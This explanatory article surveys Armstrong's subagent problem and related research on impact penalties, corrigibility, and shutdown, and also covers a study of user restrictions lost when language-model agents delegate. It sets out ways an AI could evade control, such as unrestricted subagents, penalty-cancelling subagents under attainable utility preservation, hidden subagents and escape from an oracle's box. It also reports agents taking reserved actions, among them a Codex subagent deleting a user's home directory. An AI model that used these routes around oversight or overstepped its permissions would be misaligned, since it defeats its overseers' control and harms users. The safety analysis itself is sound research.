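# Stuart Armstrong's "Stable agent, subagent-unstable" and how safety properties are lost through subagents

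## Armstrong's argument that subagents escape an agent's restrictions

The subagent problem in AI safety is that a restriction on an AI may not apply to other systems the AI builds or recruits to pursue its goal. The AI itself may reliably keep to the restriction, such as a cap on its computing power or a willingness to let people switch it off, but nothing guarantees that the other systems will be under it too. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the problem in September 2015 in *The subagent problem is really hard*, a short post he labelled a stub. He called the problem "the core failure of many ideas for AI control".

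Armstrong returned to the subagent problem several times after 2015. *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* followed in January 2016, and on 28 November 2017 he published "Stable agent, subagent-unstable" on LessWrong, a discussion forum for rationality and AI. He posted it twice within a minute. One copy has a score of two points and the other zero, and neither has a comment. The 2017 post takes about two minutes to read and links to his 2015 post, which contains the general argument. Four posts he wrote in February 2020, on penalising an AI for its impact, also link to the 2015 post.

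### Agents, utility functions and penalties

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some goal. Theorists usually write the goal as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the goal better. The agent rarely knows which outcome an action will lead to, so it averages the numbers for the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability. That average is the action's expected utility, and an expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Saying that such an agent "prefers" an action need only mean that the action has a higher expected utility than the alternatives.

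A subagent is an agent that another agent builds, programs or recruits to act for it. Armstrong thinks an exact definition is "almost impossible", but the argument can start from clear cases, such as a program that an AI writes and launches on someone else's computer.

Some restrictions are hard limits: use no more than this much energy. Others work by subtraction. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, gave the subtractive approach a general form:

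$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ is the ordinary goal, such as filtering spam or making paperclips. $R$ measures how much the AI changes the world, and $\mu$ sets how heavily that change counts. The product $\mu R$ is the impact penalty. A powerful AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have a reason to seize the Earth's resources. The penalty is meant to make it produce a few more paperclips and otherwise leave things alone, without anyone telling it in detail what to leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on $u$, at a level the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, and no bound on $R$. Without the bound on $u$, the AI might accept an enormous penalty for an even larger gain.

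Measuring impact takes a baseline, a situation to compare the actual one with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never came on. To give that world some probability, they imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call it $X$ if the signal gets through and $\neg X$ if it does not. One of their measures then takes millions or billions of unrelated variables, among them the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. With $V_w$ for the values of all these variables in a world $w$, the measure is

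$$R = \max_{w} \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

or, in words, the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of values. An AI that reorganised the planet would presumably disturb a great many of them.

The weight $\mu$ is hard to set. One could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction might take the AI from useless to dangerous.

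### From a permitted action to an unrestricted helper

Armstrong's simplest example is an AI instructed to achieve something using only a certain number of computer cycles. The rule limits only the AI's own cycles. Writing and launching another program uses some of these, though perhaps not many, but the cycles that program then uses don't count. So the AI may create a subagent with the same goal and no limit, without exceeding its own allowance. The subagent can put far more computation into the goal than the AI could, which makes success more likely, so an AI that ranks actions by their likelihood of success will create it. Armstrong notes that the same trick works for limits on energy use and other resources.

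A little notation shows what the argument depends on. Let $D$ be the best thing the agent can do directly within its limit, and $B$ the action of building a subagent. The agent builds when

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid B] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid D]$$

Tightening the limit lowers the right-hand side but barely changes the left-hand side, because most of the work under $B$ happens outside the limit. A stricter limit thus makes the subagent more attractive, until the agent can no longer build it within the limit. Armstrong himself says that the construction has to fit within the restrictions.

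For an agent with an impact penalty the condition becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid B] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid B] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid D] - \mu\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid D]$$

and nearly everything turns on whether $R$ takes in what the subagent does. If $R$ covers only the agent's own conduct, the penalty is as easy to get around as the limit on cycles. If it covers the state of the whole world, the subagent's doings count against the agent that built it.

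The argument also assumes that the agent can build a capable subagent, which some readers of Armstrong's post questioned. One commenter observed that humans are very powerful minds and still find it extremely hard to make subagents, since the whole AI problem is an attempt to make some. A reply said that people would be much better at it if they could copy their brains and modify them at will. Another suggestion was that designers might deny an AI access to its own source code. The reply was that this adds another thing that can fail, and that a world with one AI in it will have plenty of tools for building others. Another reader thought that subagents short of superintelligence would be much less dangerous without their controller. But an agent under a restriction has little reason to build a weak helper if it can build a strong one with its own motives.

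These answers are convincing for a very capable AI but less so for a moderately capable one, which might create a clumsy subagent that fails at the goal or gets in the way by pursuing a slightly different one. This risk lowers $\mathbb{E}[u \mid B]$, so the agent may do better by working within its limit.

### Rewriting a restriction and failing to pass it on

An AI can also lose a restriction in a more familiar way, by editing it out. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes programmers who build in a function that suspends the AI when somebody presses a button. If the AI later becomes able to modify itself, it would remove the function and might try to hide that it had.

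A subagent-unstable agent, by contrast, keeps the property itself but has no reason to give it to its subagents. Engineers who examined its code would find the suspend function in place, and pressing the button would stop the AI every time. The original system could therefore pass every test while an unrestricted subagent was running elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* provides terms for this. An agent is reflectively stable in some regard if, whenever it can choose how to build a successor or alter its own code, it only builds a successor that thinks similarly in that regard. A paperclip maximiser is reflectively stable in its concern for paperclips, because it only tries to build other paperclip maximisers. Reflective consistency is weaker, since it requires only that the agent would approve a successor like itself, even if it would approve other kinds too. The AI with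 the limit on cycles is at best reflectively consistent, because it might accept a successor with the same limit but will also build one without it.

*Closest stable alternative preferences* suggests why a goal might survive when a restriction does not. In it, Armstrong cites what he calls "almost a theorem": an expected utility maximiser is stable both under self-modification and when it creates successor subagents. This has many caveats, including that no other agent cares about its internal structure and that the limits of its own computing power do not affect its motivations. An agent that is not an expected utility maximiser is under pressure to become one. If its preferences are circular, others can lead it through a cycle of trades and take a little from it each time. The pressure grows with the number of related decisions it faces, and Armstrong names both self-modification and subagents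 as ways it might arrive at stable preferences.

The impact penalty $R$ does not fit this result well because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, it is not a utility function. The AI calculates $R$ with its own machinery for estimating probabilities, so altering that machinery may change $R$. One can reply that an AI committed to low impact will ensure that its future copies also have low impact, but Armstrong and Levinstein do not find this fully reassuring. If the programmers had in effect defined the probability estimates as the output of a particular box, the AI could tamper with the box.

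Armstrong and Levinstein also consider an agent that deliberately builds a restriction into its subagent. Suppose an AI has low impact only on the assumption that a second AI is off. It forms general concepts of low impact in that setting and writes them into a subagent, which then operates while the second AI is on. The concept "nothing happens if the second AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on" passes every test in the first setting. People can tell that this concept is contrived, but they know of no easy way to make a machine separate contrived concepts from natural ones. An agent that is willing to pass on its restriction may therefore still pass on the wrong version.

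### The satisficer, the oracle and the off switch

A satisficer is an agent that settles for "good enough". In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong gives the example of a satisficer whose utility is the number of paperclips and whose target is an expected utility of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and it stops. This looks much safer than an agent that never stops, but the satisficer could also meet its target by building a paperclip maximiser with a 99 per cent chance of producing a thousand paperclips. The expected utility of that plan is 990, and nothing in the satisficer's goal rules out the surplus.

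The satisficer case is weaker than the one about computer cycles, because the AI with the cycle limit has a reason to build the subagent, whereas the satisficer only lacks a reason not to. Which plan the satisficer adopts depends on how it breaks ties or which adequate plan it finds first. In the title of his 2011 post, Armstrong wrote that satisficers "want" to become maximisers, but in 2015 he wrote only that they *can* satisfice by creating one. Yudkowsky also says that a satisficer may approve of building a maximiser. Even the weaker claim is a problem for a designer who chose a satisficer to rule out maximisers.

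A boxed oracle is an AI that answers questions from inside a sealed environment. Armstrong remarks that it can stay in its box while it plots to create an unboxed copy of itself. The box confines only the original system, so it would not confine a copy that someone outside built from, for example, the oracle's answers. A low-impact design does not automatically close this route. In one version, Armstrong and Levinstein exempt the content of the AI's message from the impact penalty so that the AI can be useful. They compare worlds in which the same message was sent with the AI on and with it off. If the message contained the design of a subagent, the subagent could appear in both worlds and cancel out of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the message can still be very dangerous, and that the penalty is meant to block the other routes.

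Armstrong opens *The subagent problem is really hard* with the off switch. He writes that installing one is trivial and that motivating an AI to let people press it "can be done". He worries about an AI that has already created subagents to carry out its task, since turning off the original then achieves little. Even an AI that would willingly shut itself down has no reason to make its subagents accept shutdown too, and once they exist it has no motive to want them shut down.

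Armstrong thinks corrigibility does not solve this problem. A corrigible agent lets its operators correct it, change its goal or shut it down, but it has no current motive to build subagents that would obey the preferences it will have after a correction. He thinks a variant he calls "pre-corriged" would at least have a motive to keep control of its subagents.

### How far a limit on impact helps

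Armstrong thinks some restrictions hold up better than others. Most reduced-impact methods help, he argues, because they aim to stop the AI from having much influence by any route, including by creating a subagent. They neither forbid subagents nor require their destruction. If a subagent took over the world's factories, the variables in Armstrong and Levinstein's list would shift much as they would if the AI had done it directly, and $R$ would penalize the AI.

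Armstrong thinks the most promising approach is probably to make the AI avoid leaving any sign that it ever existed. He and Levinstein formalise this with an idealised predictor that receives a growing random sample of the data from some slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. They ask what fraction of the data the predictor needs before the evidence favours "the AI was on" over "the AI was off", or the reverse, by an expected ratio of more than ten to one. If the AI had optimised the world, a small fraction would be enough, so the penalty must be high when the fraction is small. A surviving subagent would presumably count as a sign that the AI had existed, so the AI would have a reason to remove its subagents, which a cap on influence alone does not give it.

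Armstrong warns that the protection "may not be robust". It is only as good as the definition of influence, and any remaining subagents could exploit holes in that definition. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that their list of variables has one such hole, because an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set every variable to whatever value it liked. They rely on the measure to catch the AI before it gets that far. A subagent would have to be caught just as early, so when the AI builds one, the AI's estimate of $R$ must already include what the subagent will later do.

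## Why subagents are hard to define, forbid or restrict

The most direct remedy would be to forbid the AI from building subagents, but nobody has a definition of "subagent" that specifies what the AI may not build. An AI that obeyed such a rule could not delegate its work, so a limit on its own computing power or energy would cover everything done for its goal.

### Borderline cases and how an AI could use them

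In *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong asks what counts as a subagent. His candidates include a corporation, an employee, and a thousand pieces of code that sit on different computers and occasionally communicate. He also considers an idea that spreads through the population and makes people act for the AI, and a pile of rocks with water running through it, which could be conceptual art or a slow computer. A rule broad enough to cover all of these would stop the AI from hiring anyone or persuading anyone of anything, while a narrower rule would let it use whatever the rule left out.

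Vague definitions usually work for people because few people look for borderline cases, but an AI with a strong reason to build a subagent would look for them. Armstrong (2016), in *Tackling the subagent problem*, calls an imperfect definition "simply an excuse" to create a subagent that skirts the definition's limits. He gives the example of a rule that the AI must have little influence on the world if it stops running, so that no other agent can keep pursuing its goal. The AI could comply by building powerful subagents that would reverse their own work if anyone destroyed the AI. The rule would not limit those subagents while the AI kept running.

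Armstrong's best definition in 2015 was that subagents are reactive intelligences with planning abilities. A meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large influence on the future, but a small one if a planning intelligence diverted it. One could therefore look for subagents by checking whether random events have less effect than they normally would. Armstrong sees two ways this test could fail. The AI could program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition specified. The surroundings could also make the test give the wrong result. For example, an alien agent on an asteroid might be set to optimise the solar system if and only if it detected no subagent on Earth. The absence of subagents would then produce the effects that are supposed to indicate their presence.

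*Subagents of Cartesian Frames* defines subagents exactly, but only within a mathematical model that lists an agent's options, its environment's options and the world that results from each pair. Applying the definition requires first deciding which parts of the world belong to the agent, which is the hard part when the agent is a corporation or scattered code.

### Four things to rule out, and a test with a hundred doors

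In 2016 Armstrong listed four things a designer might rule out: a subagent's existence, its creation, its influence or its independence. To rule out existence, he suggests requiring that the AI's interventions be undetectable or cause no disruption. To prevent creation, the designer could restrict the AI to a fixed set of outputs that it could not use to build a subagent. To limit influence, the designer could use a measure of importance. To rule out independence, the subagents could share the original's values, and the original could have a goal of dying along with all its subagents. Armstrong finds influence and independence particularly tricky, because a formal measure of importance has to match the informal idea, and nobody has a well-defined goal of dying. A fixed set of outputs avoids the need for a definition but makes the AI much less useful.

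Armstrong then tries to recognise a subagent by the information it processes. Clippy, an AI that wants a paperclip, knows that there is one behind one of a hundred doors, and that opening any door seals the others for ever. Clippy is about to go to sleep but can first program a simple robot to open a door. A few seconds after Clippy falls asleep, a voice will announce the right door. A robot that picks a door at random gets the paperclip 1 per cent of the time, while one that uses the announcement always gets it. The difference shows that the robot using the announcement is making a decision that Clippy could not have made in advance.

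Armstrong turns the test into a scale by adding a human guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while one with a giant cannon has to find out where the guard is standing. A robot with neither must negotiate, seduce or trick its way past, which takes far more processing. The scale would run from a prepared action, such as opening a random door, up to Clippy moving into the robot and controlling it fully.

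He expects the idea to fail "without something more", and his example suggests one reason. The robot with the bomb processes the least information and does the most harm, so a subagent that processes little information is not necessarily safe. An AI could also divide the processing among many subagents. Suppose Clippy programs a hundred robots, each to open one particular door if it hears that door's number and otherwise to stay still. Each robot alone would get the paperclip 1 per cent of the time, the same as a robot that guesses, but together they would always get it. A limit on how much each robot may process would miss them, just as a ban on programs above a certain size would miss the thousand pieces of code.

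### Choosing a subagent and choosing one's own options

In *Corrigibility thoughts I* (2017), Armstrong argues that an AI can often get the same result without a subagent, by making an ordinary decision about its own future. This difficulty would remain even with a good test for subagents. In his example, an AI wants paperclips now, but its operators may later change it to want staples. It can buy shares in General Paperclips or in Staples United, and the best way to promote either product is to take over the company that makes it.

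In one scenario, the AI trades for itself. It can buy General Paperclips shares on terms that rule out further trades (choice A), or buy them but keep the right to sell them later and buy Staples United (choice B). In another scenario, it delegates its investments to a subagent. Choice A is then a subagent that will only ever want paperclips, and choice B is a corrigible subagent that the operators can change to want staples. The two versions of A are equivalent, as are the two versions of B. Armstrong says that in most toy models one can replace a set of options with a choice of subagents, or the reverse.

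A rule that forbade the incorrigible subagent but allowed the locked-in shares would therefore achieve nothing. The equivalence is less exact outside toy models, since a real subagent can respond to events its maker did not foresee, as the robot does when it hears the announcement. Still, the AI can do much of the damage without a subagent. Armstrong concludes that the requirement to build only corrigible subagents has to be a general requirement to keep future decisions flexible.

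Armstrong then shows that flexibility is not enough either, by adding two options that destroy Staples United and most of the rest of the world.

| Option | Paperclip utility | Staple utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: locked into paperclips | 100 | 0 |
| B: can still switch | 100 or 0 | 0 or 100 |
| C: locked in, world destroyed | 101 | −1,000,000 |
| D: can still switch, world destroyed | 101 or 0 | −1,000,000 or −999,000 |

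The word "or" marks what the AI has left open. An AI that cares only about paperclips will choose C or D, because 101 is more than 100, even if its operators are almost certain to change its goal. A preference for flexibility would rule out A and C, but it would favour D over B, because the later choice changes the staple utility by 1,000 under D and by only 100 under B. All the outcomes D leaves open are terrible for staples.

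To reject D, the AI has to care about staples from the start. Suppose it gives a probability $q$ to ending up with the staple goal and counts that outcome by its staple utility. Option B is then worth 100 whatever happens, and the AI prefers it to D when

$$100 > 101(1-q) - 999{,}000\,q$$

which holds for any $q$ above roughly one in a million. This fits Armstrong's remark that a small probability of caring a bit can suffice. But the threshold depends on the numbers he chose. If destroying the world brought 110 units of paperclip utility instead of 101, $q$ would have to be about ten times as large. The AI would also need some concern for every goal its operators might later give it, and they may not yet know what those goals are. Armstrong himself warns that the boundaries of his model are very unclear.

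The example also counts against utility indifference, which aims to make an AI neutral about whether its operators change its goal. Such an AI does not care about staples before the change, so it has no reason to prefer B to D.

### Removing the reason to build one

Alex Mennen, commenting on the 2016 post, suspected that it would be much harder to stop a superintelligence from creating subagents than to design controls it has no incentive to evade by creating one. Armstrong replied that he suspected the same. Mennen's approach doesn't need a list of forbidden things, because an AI that gained nothing by handing its work to an unrestricted helper would not look for gaps in a definition.

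*Simplifying Corrigibility*, a 2024 forum post, goes further and removes subagents from the definition of corrigibility. It responds to the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky, which requires that a corrigible agent create no incorrigible agents. The post calls a property "anti-natural" if a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly capture it. Not resisting shutdown is anti-natural because almost any ranking gives the agent a reason to stay on and bring about better outcomes. But a ranking can capture the avoidance of dangerous subagents, because an incorrigible subagent that kills everyone is bad for the same reason as a nuclear war or an atmosphere without oxygen, and all of these can be ranked at the bottom. On this view, the solution is a goal that favours low-impact, reversible outcomes, which researchers can work on separately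 from shutdown.

This fits well with Armstrong's equivalence, since both treat building a subagent as one drastic action among many. But the comparison with nuclear war understates how often the problem would arise, because a capable helper is useful for almost any goal, while few goals give an AI a reason to start a nuclear war. The argument also relies mostly on a measure of impact that nobody has, as the post acknowledges. One commenter asked how anyone could tell from the physical state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032. The same question applies to a subagent that did its work and then deleted itself.

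### What the shutdown proposals do about subagents

Elliott Thornley has proposed training "POST-agents", which have preferences only between same-length trajectories. A trajectory ends when somebody shuts the agent down. A POST-agent may prefer a ten-step trajectory with many paperclips to a ten-step trajectory with few, but it has no preference between a ten-step trajectory and a twenty-step one. It should therefore not give anything up to postpone its shutdown.

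Thornley was asked whether a POST-agent might create agents that resist shutdown. He granted that it is hard to ensure it always prefers to create shutdownable ones, but gave two reasons for optimism. First, the easiest way for an AI to make another agent is to copy its own parameters, and a copy inherits the lack of preference about shutdown. Making a capable agent that does have such a preference would probably take a new training process, in which the AI would face its own problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Second, POST-agents won't give anything up to make their own early shutdown less likely, so they would not give anything up to keep the building of subagents secret, and people could notice and step in.

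The point about copying is convincing for an AI that works alone, but less so for one that can write a prompt for somebody else's model. The point about secrecy depends on whether the agent counts what happens after its own shutdown. Suppose it does, and that people who find a subagent destroy it and shut down the original too. Then, in cases where the agent is shut down early, a hidden subagent would lead to more paperclips than a visible one. The agent would have a reason to put resources into hiding the subagent even if it had no preference about how long it ran.

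In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) objects that Thornley's method can reduce performance and does not ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Hudson's alternative rewrites the agent's goal. For each action, the agent receives the return it predicts under its original goal if it could refuse all changes without losing any return, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Since the prediction already assumes the agent can refuse, it gains nothing by using resources to block the operators, and the bonus leads it to accept their changes.

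The new goal favours the same actions as the old one, apart from the choice to accept changes, so if building an unrestricted subagent was the best action before, it still is. To pass corrigibility on to subagents, Hudson therefore defines a goal as "recursively corrigible" if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create have recursively corrigible goals. But Hudson takes as given the set of actions that create agents without this property, and specifying that set requires solving the same problem that makes the ban fail.

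*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes agents that satisfy all five requirements of the original 2015 paper, including the one on subagents. It also describes a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than desired.

The most explicit treatment comes from Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026). Nayebi's agent maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

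$$U_A = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0$$

Nayebi's design rewards five things, in descending order of weight: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that success at the task cannot make up for a failure on safety. The agent's "spawn" action starts a new process from given source code, model weights or a prompt. Nayebi's definition of corrigibility requires every such process to accept shutdown, leave the switch alone and create only processes that do the same.

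Nayebi's main theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step, even if it has learned the five utilities imperfectly. But Nayebi defines the spawn action so that every new process inherits the five utilities, so the theorem does not show that the agent would choose to build corrigible subagents. The proof, in the extended 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has no separate step for these processes and counts only the original agent's failures. If an agent had ten subagents, each with the same small chance of failing as the agent itself, the chance that at least one of the eleven fails could be up to eleven times as high.

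The theorem also applies only if the agent discounts the future very steeply. Let the discount factor $\gamma$ be the value of a reward one step away as a fraction of the same reward now. Nayebi's safety margins must exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. The smallest margin is below $\alpha_4$, and $B_{\max}$ is above $4\alpha_4$ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. Nayebi gives a limit of one third at best, and suggests capping rewards when $\gamma$ is higher. When $\gamma$ is one ninth, a reward two steps away is worth little more than 1 per cent of the same reward now. An agent that short-sighted would seldom have a reason to build a subagent, but it would also be of little use for long projects.

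Outside the model, an agent might create a subagent without using the spawn action. Nayebi's examples of possible actions include "write", and an agent could write a program that someone else then runs. The agent waits for approval, which offers some protection because a person could refuse. A commenter on Armstrong's 2015 post had suggested a similar safeguard, in which the AI always asks permission before doing something new. But the person would have to judge what the program will do, and Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. This is because one can construct an agent that misbehaves if and only if some other program eventually halts, and no general method can tell whether programs halt. It is still feasible to check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

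### Language-model agents that delegate

A complete ban would also rule out useful delegation. Companies already sell systems in which one language model divides a job among several others. In July 2026 a user asked one of these, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, to clean up a single project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts this case and tests how often a user's restrictions survive delegation.

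The researchers wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each, the user asks for preparatory work and reserves certain actions for later approval. An agent might be asked to check a list of vendor payments and draft a batch without issuing any. The agents have the tools for both the preparatory work and the reserved actions, and nobody tries to trick them. Some tasks went to a single agent and some to networks of two to eight equal peers. Others went to hierarchies of one to three levels, in which supervisors divide the task and only the workers at the bottom use the tools.

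Averaged over five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, peer networks in 0.7 per cent and hierarchies in 11.7 per cent. In hierarchies, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. Adding peers made almost no difference, so the number of agents does not explain the rise. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1 per cent against about 86 per cent for peer networks. Deeper hierarchies involve more handoffs and tool use, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of depth itself.

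Xu and colleagues blame supervisors for weakening or dropping the restriction when they restate the task, but their figures support this for only some models. With three levels of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the restriction was weakened or missing in 50.5 per cent of tasks, but the workers took a reserved action in just 1 per cent. With Qwen3.7 Plus, from Alibaba, the restriction was lost in 1.3 per cent of tasks, but the workers took a reserved action in 33.5 per cent. Most of the Qwen workers that did so had apparently received the restriction and ignored it. Another language model judged whether the restriction had survived, and in a check against human labels it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the gap.

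Sol comes close to being subagent-unstable in practice. It nearly always respects the restriction when working alone, but often fails to pass the restriction on when supervising. This does little harm when the workers are also Sol. When Xu and colleagues had Sol supervise workers running GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller and cheaper model, the hierarchies took reserved actions in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 1.0 per cent for Sol alone and about 9 per cent for Nano alone. The tasks did not reward the supervisor for escaping a restriction, so the result is evidence of careless delegation, not the strategic behaviour that Armstrong describes.

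Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. In the first, each agent hands down a list of permissions that it may narrow but never widen, much as a designer might require a subagent to inherit its maker's limits. This stopped every reserved action, but the supervisors narrowed the permissions so far that the system blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the tool calls the tasks required. In the second, a separate program derives the permissions from the user's original request and checks every tool call against them. This blocked at most 3.5 per cent of the required calls and reduced reserved actions in all the models, though not to zero. It works because every worker's calls pass through the checking program, which a subagent that an AI had launched on someone else's computer would not have to use.

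## How a subagent defeats an attainable utility penalty

An impact penalty could deter an agent from building a powerful subagent if the penalty for building one were large enough. In 2020 Armstrong tested this idea on Alexander Turner's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). An agent's attainable utility for a goal is the reward it could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. AUP penalises the agent for changing its attainable utility for a range of goals, including goals it will never pursue.

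### The formula and its link to power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, describe an agent that is in some state $s$ at each step and chooses an action $a$. One of its options, written $\varnothing$, is to do nothing. Its reward for the action is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R_0(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

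The letter $R$ now stands for reward instead of impact. $R_0$ is the reward for the actual task, and $R_1$ to $R_n$ are auxiliary reward functions, which represent other goals. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for the auxiliary reward $R_i$, which is the total reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did whatever was best for $R_i$. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

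The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in attainable utility compared with doing nothing. The denominator is the total attainable utility after doing nothing. The fraction is therefore an average of the proportional changes, weighted toward goals with more attainable utility, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts against the task. An action that put every auxiliary goal out of reach would incur a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. In the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues used as tests, reaching the target square ended the episode and had this effect, so the agent received $1-\lambda$ for finishing and never finished when $\lambda$ was above 1.

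Changes in attainable utility are meant to track changes in power because most goals require some of the same things. Turner said on the AI safety podcast AXRP that an agent that dies can no longer do anything, and one that becomes faster can probably do many things better. Designers could then limit an agent's power without knowing which goals they care about. Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary rewards at random and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner.

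The attainable utility penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that expected people to switch it off could hide, which would leave its attainable utility higher than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still builds on the penalty for absolute change, but adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent runs instead of fixing it in advance.

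### A grid with two buttons

Armstrong's main example is in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, published on 24 February 2020. A robot, A, moves one square per turn, horizontally or vertically, and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Its task is to get a robot onto a blue button in the east, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on it. A red button, eight moves from A, supplies the only auxiliary reward $R$, which is also 1 the first time any robot steps on that button. Pressing the red button is not part of A's task, and $R$ is used only to measure A's power. Armstrong suggests imagining that a robot lingering nearby might escape into the real world.

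Two routes lead to the blue button. The short one takes nine moves and passes right beside the red button, while the other, a winding corridor, takes 28 moves and stays away from it. A door just west of the blue button lets robots through only eastwards, so a robot that has passed it can't turn back towards the red button.

With no subagent about, the best way to collect $R$ is to walk straight to the red button. If A is $d$ moves away, its attainable utility is

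$$V^A = \gamma^{d}$$

$V^A$ is the utility attainable if A itself, rather than another robot, set out to maximise $R$. Armstrong doesn't give a value for $\gamma$. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the attainable utility is $0.9^8 \approx 0.430$ at the start and $0.9^7 \approx 0.478$ one square closer.

The penalty for that step depends on the baseline. Under the inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world in which A has done nothing from the start, where its attainable utility would still be $\gamma^8$. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the comparison is with a world in which A did nothing at the latest step only. Armstrong leaves out the division used in AUP and at first counts only gains in attainable utility, which gives these figures for $\gamma = 0.9$:

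| Moves from the red button | Attainable utility | Penalty each turn, inaction baseline | Penalty for the step that took A there, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.430 | 0 | none (start) |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.101 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.470 | 0.090 |

If the penalty has a high enough weight under the inaction baseline, A takes the long, winding corridor. It receives a reward of $0.9^{28} \approx 0.05$ for the task and incurs no penalty, so the restriction works as the designer intended.

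### Building the subagent one piece at a time

Three pieces lie to the west of A, which can assemble them into a second robot, SA, that can do everything A can. Under the stepwise baseline, A incurs no penalty for building SA. A stays in place during the several turns of assembly, and after each turn its quickest way to the red button is still to walk there. Its attainable utility is $\gamma^8$ whether it adds the next piece or does nothing, so the difference is zero.

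A then programs SA to do nothing for two turns and after that to do whatever A wants, and attaches SA's legs last. The wait is necessary because SA might be a square nearer the red button than A. If SA could set off at once, it could get there first, which would raise A's attainable utility. With the wait, A's best option is still to walk there itself, so switching SA on incurs no penalty either.

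A does nothing from then on, so under the stepwise baseline the actual state is always the same as the state it is compared with. The penalty is therefore zero whatever SA does, and two turns later SA can act without any restriction.

Two turns would not be enough if SA were much faster than A, but Armstrong has a more general recipe. Calculating $V^A$ means imagining that A drops its task and starts to maximise $R$. So A programs SA to help or hinder it in that case, by just enough to leave its attainable utility where it would have been without SA. In one version SA takes itself apart as soon as A starts to pursue an auxiliary goal. For every auxiliary reward $R_i$ this gives

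$$Q_i(s,\text{build SA}) = Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

and every term of the penalty vanishes. Adding more auxiliary goals does not help as much as one might expect, since SA only has to react to the one A has chosen. In reality A chooses none of them. Once SA can see this, it has nothing to hold level and can get on with the task. A reader of the post drew out a simpler recipe: build a subagent slightly worse than oneself at the auxiliary goal, and set it loose.

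The stepwise baseline has this weakness because it penalises each change only once, when it happens, which is a feature its designers wanted. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the robot keeps being penalised for the unbroken vase, since the vase would have broken without it, so it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive. Turner and colleagues also list the absence of a penalty for doing nothing as an advantage.

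### How the subagent becomes powerful

In the grid with two buttons, SA gains little beyond a shortcut. In Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, the same steps lead to something closer to a takeover. The robot must walk down a very long corridor to the blue button. Every three squares, an alcove contains a glowing square, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. The red button is cut off from the rest of the grid, so only a robot that can teleport could press it, and pressing it gives a large reward $\Omega$.

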